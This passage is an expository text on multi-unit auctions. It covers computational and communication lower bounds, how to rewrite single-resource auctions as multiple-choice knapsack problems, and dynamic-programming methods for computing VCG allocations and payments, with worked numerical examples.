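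The difficulty also depends on the length of the bids. If every bidder writes out all m values, the input contains n·m numbers, and the table-filling method takes on the order of n·m² steps. This is at most the square of n·m, so the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the length of the input. With 50 bidders and 1,000 units, the method takes about 50 million steps on an input of 50,000 numbers. The reduction from Partition no longer works, because it would have to write out up to about 10⁴¹ values for each 40-digit number, which takes more than polynomial time.

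Computer scientists measure running time relative to the length of the input, so longer bids change the measurement without making the computation any faster. The hardness result therefore matters in practice when m is huge and the bids are short, as when a bidder asks for 500 million bonds in one line.

### Hiding one value

NP-hardness concerns an auctioneer that has all the bids but cannot find the best allocation quickly. If the valuations are black boxes, the auctioneer may instead be unable to learn enough about them to find it. The following proof by Nisan, for value queries, does not depend on whether P = NP.

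Suppose two bidders have the same valuation, v₁(k) = v₂(k) = k for every quantity k. Every way of dividing all m units between them has welfare m. Suppose an algorithm that always finds the best allocation runs on these valuations and chooses (m₁, m₂) without querying v₁(z) for some z ≠ m₁. Raising v₁(z) from z to z + 1 still gives a valid valuation, because v₁(z + 1) is at least z + 1 and so the values never fall.

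After the change, giving z units to bidder 1 and the rest to bidder 2 has welfare m + 1, and every other allocation has welfare at most m. But the algorithm receives the same answers as before, so it still chooses (m₁, m₂), which is no longer optimal. The same argument applies to bidder 2.

An algorithm that is always right must therefore query every value except possibly v₁(m₁) and v₂(m₂). Each bidder has m values, so this takes at least 2m − 2 queries. With four units and the allocation (2, 2), the algorithm needs at least six queries, to learn each bidder's values for one, three and four units. With a billion units, it needs about two billion queries.

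The argument depends on valuations that rise at every unit. If a valuation has only a few steps, the auctioneer can find them all with few queries. A bidder who values 1,000 units and 2,000 units equally must value every quantity in between the same, so the auctioneer only has to search ranges whose two ends differ, halving them until it has located each step. For a billion units and five steps, this takes roughly 150 queries. The auctioneer then has a complete step bid from that bidder, and any remaining difficulty is that of the knapsack problem.

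### Why better questions do not help

The bound of 2m − 2 applies only to value queries. The auctioneer could have found the raised value with one question of a different kind, by asking bidder 1 which quantity k maximises v₁(k) − k. But Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that even an auctioneer free to ask any question could not do much better. Whatever the auctioneer asks, the answers must contain at least m − 1 bits in the worst case, where a bit is one yes/no answer.

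Their proof needs a large family of auctions that the auctioneer has to tell apart. Choose any set S of quantities between 1 and m − 1. Bidder 1 values k units at k + 1 if k is in S and at k otherwise. Call this valuation v_S. Bidder 2 has the partner valuation

$$u_S(k) = m - v_S(m-k).$$

If bidder 1 gets k units and bidder 2 gets the other m − k, their values add up to v_S(k) + (m − v_S(k)) = m, so every split has the same welfare. (Nisan's survey gives a slightly different partner valuation, with which most splits would be worth m + 1.) There are 2^(m−1) possible sets S, and each gives one such pair of valuations.

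With three units, S = {1} gives bidder 1 the values 2, 2 and 3 for one, two and three units, and gives bidder 2 the partner values 1, 1 and 3. T = {2} gives bidder 1 the values 1, 3 and 3, and bidder 2 the partner values 0, 2 and 3. The table shows the welfare of each split when both bidders' values come from the same set and when they come from different sets.

| Bidder 1's and bidder 2's valuations | 0 and 3 units | 1 and 2 units | 2 and 1 units | 3 and 0 units |
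|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_S and u_S | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| v_T and u_T | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| v_S and u_T | 3 | **4** | 2 | 3 |
| v_T and u_S | 3 | 2 | **4** | 3 |

Suppose the auctioneer received the same answers from the pair (v_S, u_S) as from the pair (v_T, u_T). It would then also receive those answers from the mixed pair (v_S, u_T). The auctioneer's first question is always the same. If it goes to bidder 1, the answer depends only on v_S, so it matches the answer from (v_S, u_S). If it goes to bidder 2, the answer depends only on u_T, so it matches the answer from (v_T, u_T). The same answer leads to the same next question, and so on until the auctioneer chooses the same allocation. By the same reasoning, it also receives the same answers from (v_T, u_S) and chooses the same allocation.

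No allocation is optimal for both mixed pairs. In the example, the only optimal allocation for (v_S, u_T) gives one unit to bidder 1 and two to bidder 2, and its welfare is only 2 for (v_T, u_S). In general, two different sets S and T differ on some quantity k. Suppose k is in S but not in T. For (v_S, u_T), giving bidder 1 k units yields the maximum welfare of m + 1, and only quantities in S but not in T do so. For (v_T, u_S), those allocations have a welfare of m − 1, while giving all the units to one bidder has a welfare of m.

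So each of the 2^(m−1) pairs must produce a different sequence of answers. With at most m − 2 yes/no answers, there are at most 2^(m−2) sequences, so at least one pair needs m − 1 or more answers. Computer scientists call such a family of inputs a fooling set, because an algorithm that communicates too little fails to distinguish at least two of its members.

If each answer is a 40-bit number, an auctioneer selling a billion units needs at least 25 million questions in the worst case. This bound and the one for value queries hold even with only two bidders, although an auction between two single-minded bidders can be solved quickly. They would also hold if P = NP, because they limit how much the auctioneer can learn, not how fast it can compute. Neither bound applies when bidders submit short written bids.

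### What the answers must reveal

The bound of m − 1 bits holds even if an all-knowing adviser gives the auctioneer the best allocation and only has to prove that no other allocation is better. Dobzinski and Nisan add that finding just the welfare of the best allocation also takes a number of bits proportional to m.

This is hard because, as Nisan and Segal show, any method that finds the best allocation must also find prices that support it. Each bidder has a price list, with a price for every quantity, and at these prices the chosen allocation gives each bidder its highest profit and the seller its highest revenue. With diminishing marginal values, a single clearing price per unit is enough. In general, the lists may need a separate price for every quantity.

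For example, with the pairs (v_S, u_S), every split has the same welfare, m, which is the sum of bidder 1's profit, bidder 2's profit and the seller's revenue. At supporting prices, the chosen split maximizes each of the three. None of them can be smaller at another split, because one of the others would then have to be larger to keep the total at m. Bidder 1's profit is therefore the same at every quantity, so the bidder's price list equals its valuation up to a constant. To find the prices, the auctioneer has to learn the whole valuation.

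Incentives play no part in this result. It holds even if the bidders answer every question honestly.

Finding the exact optimum can take far more communication than finding a close approximation. Suppose that ten bidders each value the whole supply of a billion units at between $500,000 and $1 million, and that they round all their values to the nearest $500. Each bidder's rounded value then rises at most 2,000 times, and reporting the position of each rise takes 30 bits, so all ten bidders together send at most 600,000 bits. Rounding lowers welfare by at most $5,000, which is at most 1 per cent of the optimum. Finding the exact optimum can require a billion bits. Nisan and Segal prove that for any fixed number of bidders and fixed percentage error, the communication needed for an approximation grows only with log m. But VCG's guarantee of truthfulness depends on finding the exact optimum.

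### How large m has to be

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen treat auctions of identical units as a standard example of computation being the main obstacle to maximising welfare. Nisan cautions, however, that the difficulty matters in practice only when the number of units, m, is very large.

The number of units for sale can also overstate the difficulty. If every bidder asks for a multiple of a million bonds, a sale of a billion bonds amounts to a sale of 1,000 lots, and the auctioneer can solve it exactly with a small table. A hard auction needs many bidders whose quantities share no large common factor, as well as values with many digits. The proof from Partition shows that no fast algorithm solves every such auction if P ≠ NP, but it doesn't show that a typical one is hard.

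## Rewriting a single-resource auction as a multiple-choice knapsack problem

An auction is an ordinary knapsack problem only if every bidder wants a single quantity. In the following sale of five units, bidders A and C each submit a step bid with two options.

| Bidder | Bid |
|---|---|
| A | 7 for 2 units, or 11 for 4 units |
| B | 10 for 3 units |
| C | 4 for 1 unit, or 9 for 3 units |

No price per unit clears this market. As the price falls from above 4 towards zero, total demand jumps from 0 to 1, 3, 6, 8 and finally 10 units, and is never 5.

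If the auctioneer treated the five options as separate knapsack items, one bidder could win twice. With seven units for sale, the best packing would contain B's option and both of C's, for a total of 23. That total includes 4 + 9 = 13 for C, but C would receive four units, which it values at only 9. The highest welfare with seven units is 21.

### The problem with classes

The multiple-choice knapsack problem (MCKP) adds the missing rule by dividing the items into classes and requiring the solver to pick exactly one item from each. Every item has a weight and a profit, and the task is to maximize total profit without exceeding a weight limit. *The Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem* (1979) defines it as a binary knapsack problem with "disjoint multiple-choice constraints". "Binary" means that the solver takes an item whole or leaves it, and "disjoint" means that no item belongs to two classes.

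*Solution Methods for the Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem and Their Applications* (Szkaliczki, 2025) surveys uses of the problem, many of them unrelated to auctions. In one, land managers in Australia choose actions against several invasive plants on a limited budget. Each action's cost is its weight, and its expected impact is its profit.

Let q_ij and v_ij be the weight and profit of item j in class i, and let z_ij be 1 if the solver picks that item and 0 if not. With n classes and a weight limit of m, the problem is

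$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} v_{ij}\,z_{ij}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} q_{ij}\,z_{ij}\le m,\\
& \sum_{j} z_{ij}=1 \ \text{ for every class } i,\qquad z_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

### From the auction to the knapsack

The letters are those of the auction because the translation only relabels the bids.

| Auction | MCKP |
|---|---|
| Bidder i | Class i |
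| Option: q units for a value of v | Item with weight q and profit v |
| Winning nothing | Item with weight 0 and profit 0 |
| m units for sale | Weight limit m |
| Welfare | Total profit |

The zero item is necessary because MCKP takes one item from every class, while a bidder may win nothing. Pawlewicz (2026), in *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items*, uses the name Selective MCKP for the version that allows at most one item per class, and adds zero items to turn it into the standard problem. (He writes n for the total number of items. Here that number is N + n, for the N options in the bids and one zero item per bidder.)

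In the five-unit sale, A's class contains (0, 0), (2, 7) and (4, 11), B's contains (0, 0) and (3, 10), and C's contains (0, 0), (1, 4) and (3, 9). There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 ways to pick one item from each class. Eleven of them have a total weight of 5 or less, and the best of these, with two units for A and three for B, has a welfare of 17.

The proof that the two problems have the same best total takes an argument in each direction:

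- Take any selection of items within the weight limit and give each bidder the quantity in its selected item. The bidders receive at most m units in total. Under a step bid, each bidder values its quantity at no less than the selected option, so welfare is at least the total profit.
- Take any allocation that gives x_i units to each bidder i. For each bidder, select the most valuable option that asks for x_i units or fewer, or the zero item if there is none. The selected items weigh at most as much as the units in the allocation, so they fit. Their total profit equals the welfare exactly.

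The highest welfare and the highest profit are therefore equal, since each is at least as large as the other. A solver that finds a selection with the highest profit has also found an allocation with the highest welfare.

Suppose the auctioneer hands out only quantities that bidders asked for, and in every bid a larger quantity has a higher value. Then selections and allocations correspond one to one, with the same totals. Ignoring other allocations doesn't lower the maximum total value. For example, giving A three units is worth 7, the same as giving it two.

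An approximate knapsack solution also gives an approximately optimal allocation. If a selection's profit is 1 per cent below the maximum, the welfare of the resulting allocation is at most 1 per cent below the maximum.

The translation takes time proportional to the length of the step bids. Unlike the method with forbidden ranges, it also handles a minimum order without extra work, because a bidder who wants at least five units lists no smaller option.

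*Simple Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Rich Advertising Auctions* (Aggarwal, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2022) applies the same model to advertising space on a search page. An advertiser states what a click is worth and submits several versions of its advertisement, of which the search engine shows at most one. If a click is worth $2, a three-line version that 5 per cent of users click is worth 10 cents, and a six-line version that 8 per cent click is worth 16 cents. The advertiser's class then contains (3, 10), (6, 16) and the zero item, and the weight limit is the number of lines on the page. The search engine can see how much space a version takes and can predict its click rate, so an advertiser can lie only by misstating the value of a click or by withholding versions.

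### From the knapsack back to an auction

Rewriting an MCKP as an auction takes one more step, because an MCKP class may have no zero item. Suppose a laptop maker must choose one processor and one screen and can spend at most 10.

| Part | Cost | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Processor 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Processor 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Screen 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Screen 2 | 5 | 7 |

Leaving out the screen is not an option, so "winning nothing" has no counterpart here. Pawlewicz gets around this by treating the lightest item in each class as already chosen and the other items as upgrades to it. If item 1 is the lightest in class i, upgrade j has weight q_ij − q_i1 and profit v_ij − v_i1, and the new weight limit is

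$$m' = m - \sum_{i} q_{i1}.$$

The two cheapest parts cost 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 to spend. In the resulting auction of five units, the processor bidder offers 4 for two units or 9 for five, and the screen bidder offers 3 for two. The best allocation gives the processor bidder all five units, for a welfare of 9. Adding the cheapest parts' scores of 5 and 4 to this welfare gives 18, the score of processor 3 with screen 1.

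Before the subtraction, the solver has to check that the lightest items together fit within the limit. If they don't, the MCKP has no solution, whereas the auction always has one because the auctioneer can sell nothing. The solver also has to delete any item that weighs at least as much as another in its class without having a higher profit. Every remaining upgrade then has a positive weight and a positive profit, as an option in a bid should.

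Subtracting the lightest items changes percentage errors. In the five-unit auction, an allocation with welfare 10 per cent below the best would have a welfare of 8.1. Its laptop score would be 17.1, which is 5 per cent below the best score.

### Which translation proves what

Funaro and colleagues write that the optimisation in a single-resource VCG auction reduces to MCKP, "which is NP-hard". That is true, but a reduction in this direction shows only that an algorithm for MCKP can also solve the auction, not that the auction is hard.

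Showing that the auction problem is hard requires the opposite translation, from a known hard problem to the auction. An ordinary knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, becomes an MCKP if each item is put in its own class with a zero item, so MCKP is NP-hard too. The same classes describe an auction with single-minded bidders. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly call the advertising problem intractable because it generalises the knapsack problem, and Szkaliczki makes the same argument for MCKP.

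The normalisation turns every MCKP that has a solution into an auction with step bids, so it goes further than the single-minded case. The two problems are therefore equally hard, apart from the short time the translations take. An auctioneer with step bids can use a general MCKP solver without losing speed, since any faster method for these auctions would also solve MCKP faster.

Pawlewicz points out that the fastest algorithms for the ordinary knapsack problem with small items depend on combining items freely, which the limit of one item per class prevents. Turning the items into upgrades doesn't remove the limit, because each class still allows only one upgrade.

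### Options the auctioneer can delete

An option is dominated if the same bidder offers at least as much for the same number of units or fewer. If A also bid 6 for three units, its bid of 7 for two would dominate that option. The auctioneer can delete dominated options, because replacing one with the option that dominates it gives a selection that still fits and has at least the same profit. If two options are identical, the auctioneer keeps one.

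To find the dominated options, the auctioneer sorts each bid's options by quantity, putting the higher value first when quantities are equal. It then keeps an option only if its value is higher than that of every option before it. For example, the buyer described by Kothari and colleagues has 21 options, from 5 to 25 units, and its price falls from $10 a unit to $8 at ten units and $7 at twenty. Ten units are worth $80 and eleven are worth $88, less than the $90 for nine. Twenty units are worth $140 and 21 are worth $147, less than the $152 for nineteen. The auctioneer deletes these four options and keeps the other 17.

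Deleting dominated options leaves the highest welfare unchanged, both with all bidders present and with any one absent, so it doesn't change VCG payments. This assumes that the seller may leave units unsold. A seller who had to allocate every unit might need a dominated option because it uses more units.

The auctioneer can also delete options for more than m units. If the bidders' largest remaining options total at most m units, each bidder gets its largest option and pays nothing, because no bidder's presence reduces what the others get.

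Deleting options that meet only a weaker kind of dominance, called LP-dominance, can rule out the best allocation. An option is LP-dominated if a solver that can take fractions of options, as in the linear programming (LP) relaxation, never needs it. Suppose three units are for sale, D bids 1 for one unit or 6 for two, and E bids 10 for two units. D's one-unit option is LP-dominated because half of the two-unit option would provide one unit at a value of 3. But an auctioneer can't grant half an option. The best allocation gives two units to E and one to D for a welfare of 11, and without D's one-unit option the best is 10. Pawlewicz's algorithm ignores LP-dominated options when it builds a starting solution, but restores them when it searches for the exact optimum.

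### A seller who values the units

So far, unsold units have been worthless. If the seller has a use for them or must pay to produce them, the auctioneer can add a class for the seller, in which the profit of the item for k units is the seller's gain from leaving k units unsold.

Suppose the first three units in the five-unit sale cost the seller nothing to make and the last two cost 4 each. Making one unit fewer saves 4 and making two fewer saves 8, so the seller's class contains (0, 0), (1, 4) and (2, 8). The best selection now sells two units to A and one to C and leaves two unmade, for a total of 7 + 4 + 8 = 19. Selling to A and B, the best choice without costs, totals 17. Subtracting the cost of making all five units, which is 8, gives net values of 11 and 9.

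A reserve price, the lowest price per unit that the seller will accept, works the same way. With a reserve of r, the seller's class has an item with weight k and profit r·k for every k up to m, which is a long list if m is large. The auctioneer can avoid writing it out. If the winners take q_i units each at values v_i, the total profit is

$$\sum_i v_i + r\Big(m-\sum_i q_i\Big) = rm + \sum_i (v_i - r\,q_i).$$

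The term rm is the same for every selection, so it is enough to subtract r·q from the value of each option and delete any option whose value becomes negative. With a reserve of 3.40, A's option for two units drops from 7 to 0.20 and C's option for one unit drops from 4 to 0.60. B's option falls to −0.20 and A's and C's larger options also become negative, so all of these are deleted. A wins two units, C wins one, and the seller keeps two.

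Under the VCG rule, each winner pays at least r per unit if the seller's class counts as one of the other bidders. Without a winner of q units, the seller could keep those units and gain r·q, so the winner's presence reduces the others' total value by at least that much. Here A pays 6.80 and C pays 3.40.

Honest bidding remains best because the seller's class acts as one more bidder whose report the others can't change, so the seller must fix the profits in that class before seeing the bids. In *Vickrey Auctions with Reserve Pricing*, Ausubel and Cramton (2004) study a more general design in which the number of units for sale depends on the bids, and show that truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy if each bidder's value depends only on its own information. A reserve above the seller's true value can raise revenue, but it reduces welfare when the seller keeps units that a bidder values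 more.

### Bids that become too long

The translation is quick for step bids because each option becomes one item. A piecewise-linear bid must first be converted to a step bid, which can multiply its length by m. Kothari and colleagues reject this conversion for their own bid format, which sets prices over ranges, because it "explodes the problem size".

They instead use the fact that some best allocation has at most one bidder strictly inside one of its quantity ranges. Suppose one bidder pays $8 a unit for 10 to 19 units and gets 15, and another pays $7 a unit for 20 to 25 units and gets 22. Moving two units from the second bidder to the first raises the total value from $274 to $276 and brings the second bidder down to 20, the lower end of its range. Moving units to the bidder with the higher price never lowers the total, so the same exchange can be repeated until at most one bidder is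 strictly inside a range.

The auctioneer can try each bidder, with each of its ranges, as the exception. For the other bidders, it needs only the endpoints of their ranges, which form a small MCKP. The exceptional bidder takes as many of the remaining units as its range allows. The number of items depends on the number of ranges in the bids, not on m. Kothari and colleagues develop this method for a buyer choosing among suppliers and state that the case of a sale is symmetric.

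Full conversion to MCKP can still be worthwhile. Szkaliczki reports that Kameshwaran and Narahari tried several formulations of a knapsack problem with piecewise-linear values, and that a general-purpose solver solved the MCKP-based one fastest.

A divisible resource causes a different difficulty, because standard table-filling solvers need whole-number weights. Hossain and Ahmed multiply each requested data rate and the total bandwidth by a scaling factor and round both down. Rounding requests down can overfill the link. Suppose the link carries 10 gigabytes per second, three transfers need 3.9 each, and the unit is one gigabyte per second. The rounded requests total 9 and seem to fit, but the transfers actually need 11.7. A smaller unit reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Rounding requests up and the total down guarantees that the winners fit, though it may exclude a bid that would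 have just fit.

### Rules that do not fit

Some extra rules fit into MCKP easily. The auctioneer can cap one bidder's quantity by deleting that bidder's options above the cap. Two limits on the same quantity reduce to the smaller one. Hossain and Ahmed use this when both the network and the processors behind it restrict how fast a computing centre can take in data.

A limit on the total number of winners doesn't fit, because MCKP's only weight limit already caps the number of units. It would require a second weight limit, under which every option except the zero item weighs 1. Aggarwal and colleagues test extensions of their method for pages that can show only a limited number of advertisements, but these extensions are heuristics without a guarantee.

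MCKP can sometimes express a rule that two bidders can't both win. If A and B exclude each other, the auctioneer puts all their options into one class with a single zero item. This works when the bidders fall into separate groups with at most one winner in each. If A excludes B and B excludes C, but A and C may both win, no arrangement into classes expresses the rule. Szkaliczki describes the general version as a knapsack problem with conflicts, of which MCKP is a special case.

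MCKP also can't represent a bidder whose value depends on what others receive. Suppose A's two units are worth 7 if B gets nothing but only 3 if B wins its three units, perhaps because B is a competitor. Selling to A alone is worth 7, selling to B alone is worth 10, and selling to both is worth 13. The two items would need fixed profits of 7 and 10, which total 17 instead of 13 when both are chosen. Advertising has this problem whenever one advertisement draws clicks away from another.

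If only a few bidders affect one another, the auctioneer can merge them into one class with an item for every combination of their options. For A and B this takes 3 × 2 = 6 items, and the item that serves both has weight 5 and profit 13. For ten bidders with four options each, including "nothing", it takes 4^10 items, or about a million.

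## Computing the allocation and the payments exactly

The five-unit sale has only 18 possible selections, so the auctioneer could check them all by hand. With 50 bidders and two options each, there are about 7 × 10²³. Dynamic programming finds the best selection without listing them all. It solves the sale for the first bidder alone, then for the first two, then for the first three, and so on. At each stage it stores the best total for every possible number of units. According to *Solution Methods for the Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem and Their Applications*, dynamic programming is the most popular way to solve MCKP.

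### A table indexed by quantity

Let T_i(k) be the highest total value that the first i bidders can get from at most k units. With no bidders the total is zero, so T_0(k) = 0 for every k. Each later row follows from the one before it:

$$T_i(k) = \max_{0\le j\le k}\big[\,v_i(j) + T_{i-1}(k-j)\,\big].$$

To compute T_i(k), the auctioneer tries every quantity j ≤ k for bidder i and leaves the other k − j units to the earlier bidders, whose best total is already in the previous row. The last entry, T_n(m), is the highest welfare.

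With step bids, the only quantities worth trying are the ones the bidder listed. If bidder i offers v_ij for q_ij units in its option j, the rule becomes

$$T_i(k) = \max\Big\{\,T_{i-1}(k),\ \max_{j:\,q_{ij}\le k}\big[\,v_{ij} + T_{i-1}(k-q_{ij})\,\big]\Big\},$$

where the first term covers the case in which bidder i wins nothing.

In the five-unit sale, A bids 7 for two units or 11 for four, B bids 10 for three, and C bids 4 for one or 9 for three. The table has one row for each stage.

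| Bidders included | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The last entry is the highest welfare among three cases. If C gets nothing, A and B share five units for a total of 17. If C gets one unit, A and B share four, for 4 + 11 = 15. If C gets three, they share two, for 9 + 7 = 16. The highest welfare is therefore 17.

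The rest of the bottom row gives the highest welfare for every smaller supply, so the seller can also use it to choose how many units to make. Suppose again that the first three units cost the seller nothing to make and the last two cost 4 each. Making three units then gives a net value of 11, making four gives 14 − 4 = 10, and making five gives 17 − 8 = 9, so the seller should make three.

### Why the table is correct

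No entry is too high, because every total the auctioneer compares comes from a feasible allocation. No entry is too low either. If the best way to share k units among the first i bidders gives j units to bidder i, the earlier bidders share at most k − j units. If the previous row is correct, their total is at most T_{i−1}(k − j), so the auctioneer compares a total at least as high as the best one. The row for zero bidders is correct, so by induction every later row is correct.

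Funaro and colleagues prove the central step in a more general form. In an optimal allocation, any group of bidders, not just the first i, must share the units it holds in a way that maximizes the group's total value, since otherwise the auctioneer could reallocate those units within the group and raise total welfare. The auctioneer can therefore merge bidders in any order, and can also merge two rows that each cover several bidders. The payment method below depends on this.

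Their version also accepts bids in which extra units lower the value. Their example is a program that runs more slowly with more memory because it spends longer clearing out unused data. The same recurrence handles these bids because it already considers giving a bidder fewer units and leaving some unsold.

### Recovering the allocation

The bottom-right entry gives the welfare but not the winners. To find them, the auctioneer works backwards from that entry, checking at each row which case produced the maximum.

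1. The total of 17 for all three bidders equals the total for A and B with five units, so C gets nothing and five units remain.
2. The total of 17 for A and B is 10 + 7, from three units for B and A's best use of two. B gets three units and two remain.
3. A's total of 7 for two units comes from its two-unit option, so A gets two units.

If the auctioneer records the winning choice whenever it fills an entry, this takes one lookup per bidder.

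With 1,000 bidders and a million units, those records have a billion entries, which take 8 gigabytes if each holds an eight-byte total. Storing only the choices takes 1 gigabyte if every bidder has at most 255 options, because each choice then fits in a single byte. An auctioneer who wants only the welfare can keep one row and overwrite it for each new bidder.

In the one-row version, the auctioneer has to start at k = m and work down, so that the smaller entries still belong to the previous stage. At each k it has to compare all of the bidder's options before moving on. If it goes through the whole row for C's one-unit option and then again for C's three-unit option, the second pass uses entries that already include the one-unit option, and C can win both, as it could when its options were separate knapsack items.

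An auctioneer with little memory can also recover the winners without storing every row. It splits the bidders into two groups, keeps only the final row for each group, and uses those rows to find the best division of the m units between the groups. It then repeats the process within each group, using that group's share of the units. In the example, the best division gives two units to A and three to B and C together, for a total value of 7 + 10 = 17. A second round gives all three of those units to B. If each split divides the options about equally, each round takes about half as many steps as the one before, so the whole process takes about twice as long as filling the table once.

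### Running time

When every bidder submits a full table of values, computing the entry for k units requires comparing k + 1 quantities. A row therefore takes about m²/2 comparisons, and n bidders take on the order of n·m² steps. With step bids, each of the N options requires one comparison per entry, so the total is on the order of m·N steps. The following figures assume ten bidders, with ten options each in the step-bid column, and a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

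| Units for sale | Full tables (n·m² steps) | Step bids (m·N steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁷, or a hundredth of a second | 10⁵, or a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹³, or nearly 3 hours | 10⁸, or a tenth of a second |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10¹⁹, or over 300 years | 10¹¹, or under 2 minutes |

These figures illustrate pseudo-polynomial running time. Raising m from a thousand to a million adds three digits to the input, but it makes the full-table method a million times slower and the step-bid method a thousand times slower. For the same increase in m, an algorithm whose running time grew with the cube of the number of digits would take about five times as long.

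The number of bidders is much less of a problem, since doubling it only doubles the number of steps. The method is therefore practical for thousands of bidders if the number of units is moderate. Nisan expects the full-table version to become impractical with as few as a million units, and the table above supports this for any sale that has to finish within minutes. With step bids, memory may become the limit before running time does. At a billion units, ten rows of eight-byte totals take 80 gigabytes.

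### A table indexed by value

If there are very many units but the bids are small whole numbers, the auctioneer can swap the roles of quantity and value. Let U_i(V) be the fewest units with which the first i bidders can reach a total value of exactly V, or infinity if they cannot reach it. With no bidders, a total of 0 takes zero units and every other total is out of reach. The rule for adding a bidder is

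$$U_i(V) = \min\Big\{\,U_{i-1}(V),\ \min_{j:\,v_{ij}\le V}\big[\,q_{ij} + U_{i-1}(V-v_{ij})\,\big]\Big\}.$$

The highest welfare is the largest V for which U_n(V) is at most m. For the five-unit sale, the final row has these entries up to a total of 21:

| Total value | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest units | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

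The largest total that five units can reach is 17, as before. With six units, the next higher total is 19, but 21 is also possible, by giving two units to A, three to B and one to C.

The number of columns depends on P, the sum of every bidder's highest bid, rather than on the number of units, so the method takes on the order of P·N steps. Suppose ten bidders with ten options each compete for a billion bonds, and every bid is a whole number of at most 1,000. Then P is at most 10,000 and the table takes about a million steps, compared with 10¹¹ for the table indexed by quantity. This advantage disappears when bidders state their values precisely. If each bids up to $3 million in whole cents, P can be 3 billion, and the table can take 3 × 10¹¹ steps. Rounding the values would shorten the table, but the result would no longer be exact.

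*Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (Schestag, 2025), a dissertation on choosing which species to protect with limited money, lists the same two running times for MCKP, the budget times the number of items or the target value times the number of items. Kothari and colleagues use a version of the value table for a buyer choosing among suppliers, which stores the most units the buyer can get for each amount of money. Pawlewicz describes the table indexed by capacity as essentially the only pseudo-polynomial method known for MCKP before his own.

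The two tables contain the same information about the best allocations. In the value table, the total of 10 for three units is useless because three units also reach 11. Deleting all such entries, and those that need more than five units, leaves 0, 4, 7, 11, 14 and 17 for zero to five units, which is the bottom row of the quantity table. The auctioneer can store just these pairs of units and value. The list has at most min(m, P) + 1 pairs, so it is no longer than a row of either table, and the auctioneer doesn't need to choose between them in advance. But the auctioneer has to sort the pairs and delete the useless ones after adding each bidder.

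When both the quantities and the values are large, a third kind of table still works if the bidders use only a few different quantities. Suppose the seller offers packs of 300,007 and 500,009 units, and each of 100 bidders states a value for each pack size but can win only one pack. The number of units sold depends only on how many packs of each size are sold, so the auctioneer stores the highest total value for each pair of counts. There are only 5,151 pairs with at most 100 packs in total. For each bidder and each pair, the auctioneer compares three cases, in which the bidder wins no pack, the smaller pack or the larger one. The table therefore takes about 1.5 million steps, however many units are for sale. Schestag proves that with d pack sizes the number of steps grows roughly as n^d·N, which is polynomial for any fixed d but becomes impractical after a handful of sizes.

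### Payments from two sets of tables

After finding the allocation, the auctioneer needs W_{−i}, the best welfare the other bidders could achieve without i, for each winner i. The simplest way to compute it is to remove each winner in turn and refill the table. With 1,000 bidders, ten options each, a million units and 500 winners, filling the table once takes 10¹⁰ steps, or 10 seconds at a billion steps per second. Filling it 501 times, once for the allocation and once for each winner, takes about 84 minutes.

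Funaro and colleagues avoid most of this by merging the bidders a second time in reverse order. Let R_i(k) be the highest total that bidders i to n can get from at most k units. The first set of tables already has a row for the bidders before i, and the second has a row for the bidders after i. Together they cover everyone except bidder i, so

$$W_{-i} = \max_{0\le k\le m}\big[\,T_{i-1}(k) + R_{i+1}(m-k)\,\big].$$

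Once both sets of tables exist, computing each winner's payment takes only m + 1 additions, regardless of the number of bidders. In the example with 500 winners, the tables take 2 × 10¹⁰ steps and the payments another 5 × 10⁸, so the whole computation takes about 20 seconds.

For the five-unit sale, the reverse rows are as follows.

| Bidders included | 0 units | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | 4 units | 5 units |
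|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B and C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

The welfare without A is the last entry for B and C, which is 14. The welfare without C is the last entry for A and B in the original table, which is 17. To get the welfare without B, the auctioneer combines A's row with C's row by trying every way of dividing the five units between them.

| Units for A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
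|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best value | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| C's best value from the rest | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 11 |

The highest total value is 16, reached by giving two units to A and three to C. Each bidder's payment is the highest total value possible without that bidder, minus the value the other bidders get in the chosen allocation.

| Bidder | Units | Value | Welfare without the bidder | Others' value in the allocation | Payment | Profit |
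|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The seller receives 13. B pays far more than A because, without B, C would have used all three of B's units to get a value of 9. Without A, C would have received only one more unit, for a value of 4, and A's other unit would have stayed unsold.

The auctioneer can avoid storing both sets of tables by keeping the original rows and building the reverse rows one at a time, starting with the last bidder. Before merging bidder i into the current reverse row, it joins that row with the stored row T_{i−1} to get W_{−i}, then overwrites the reverse row. This takes 8 gigabytes of memory in the example with 1,000 bidders and a million units.

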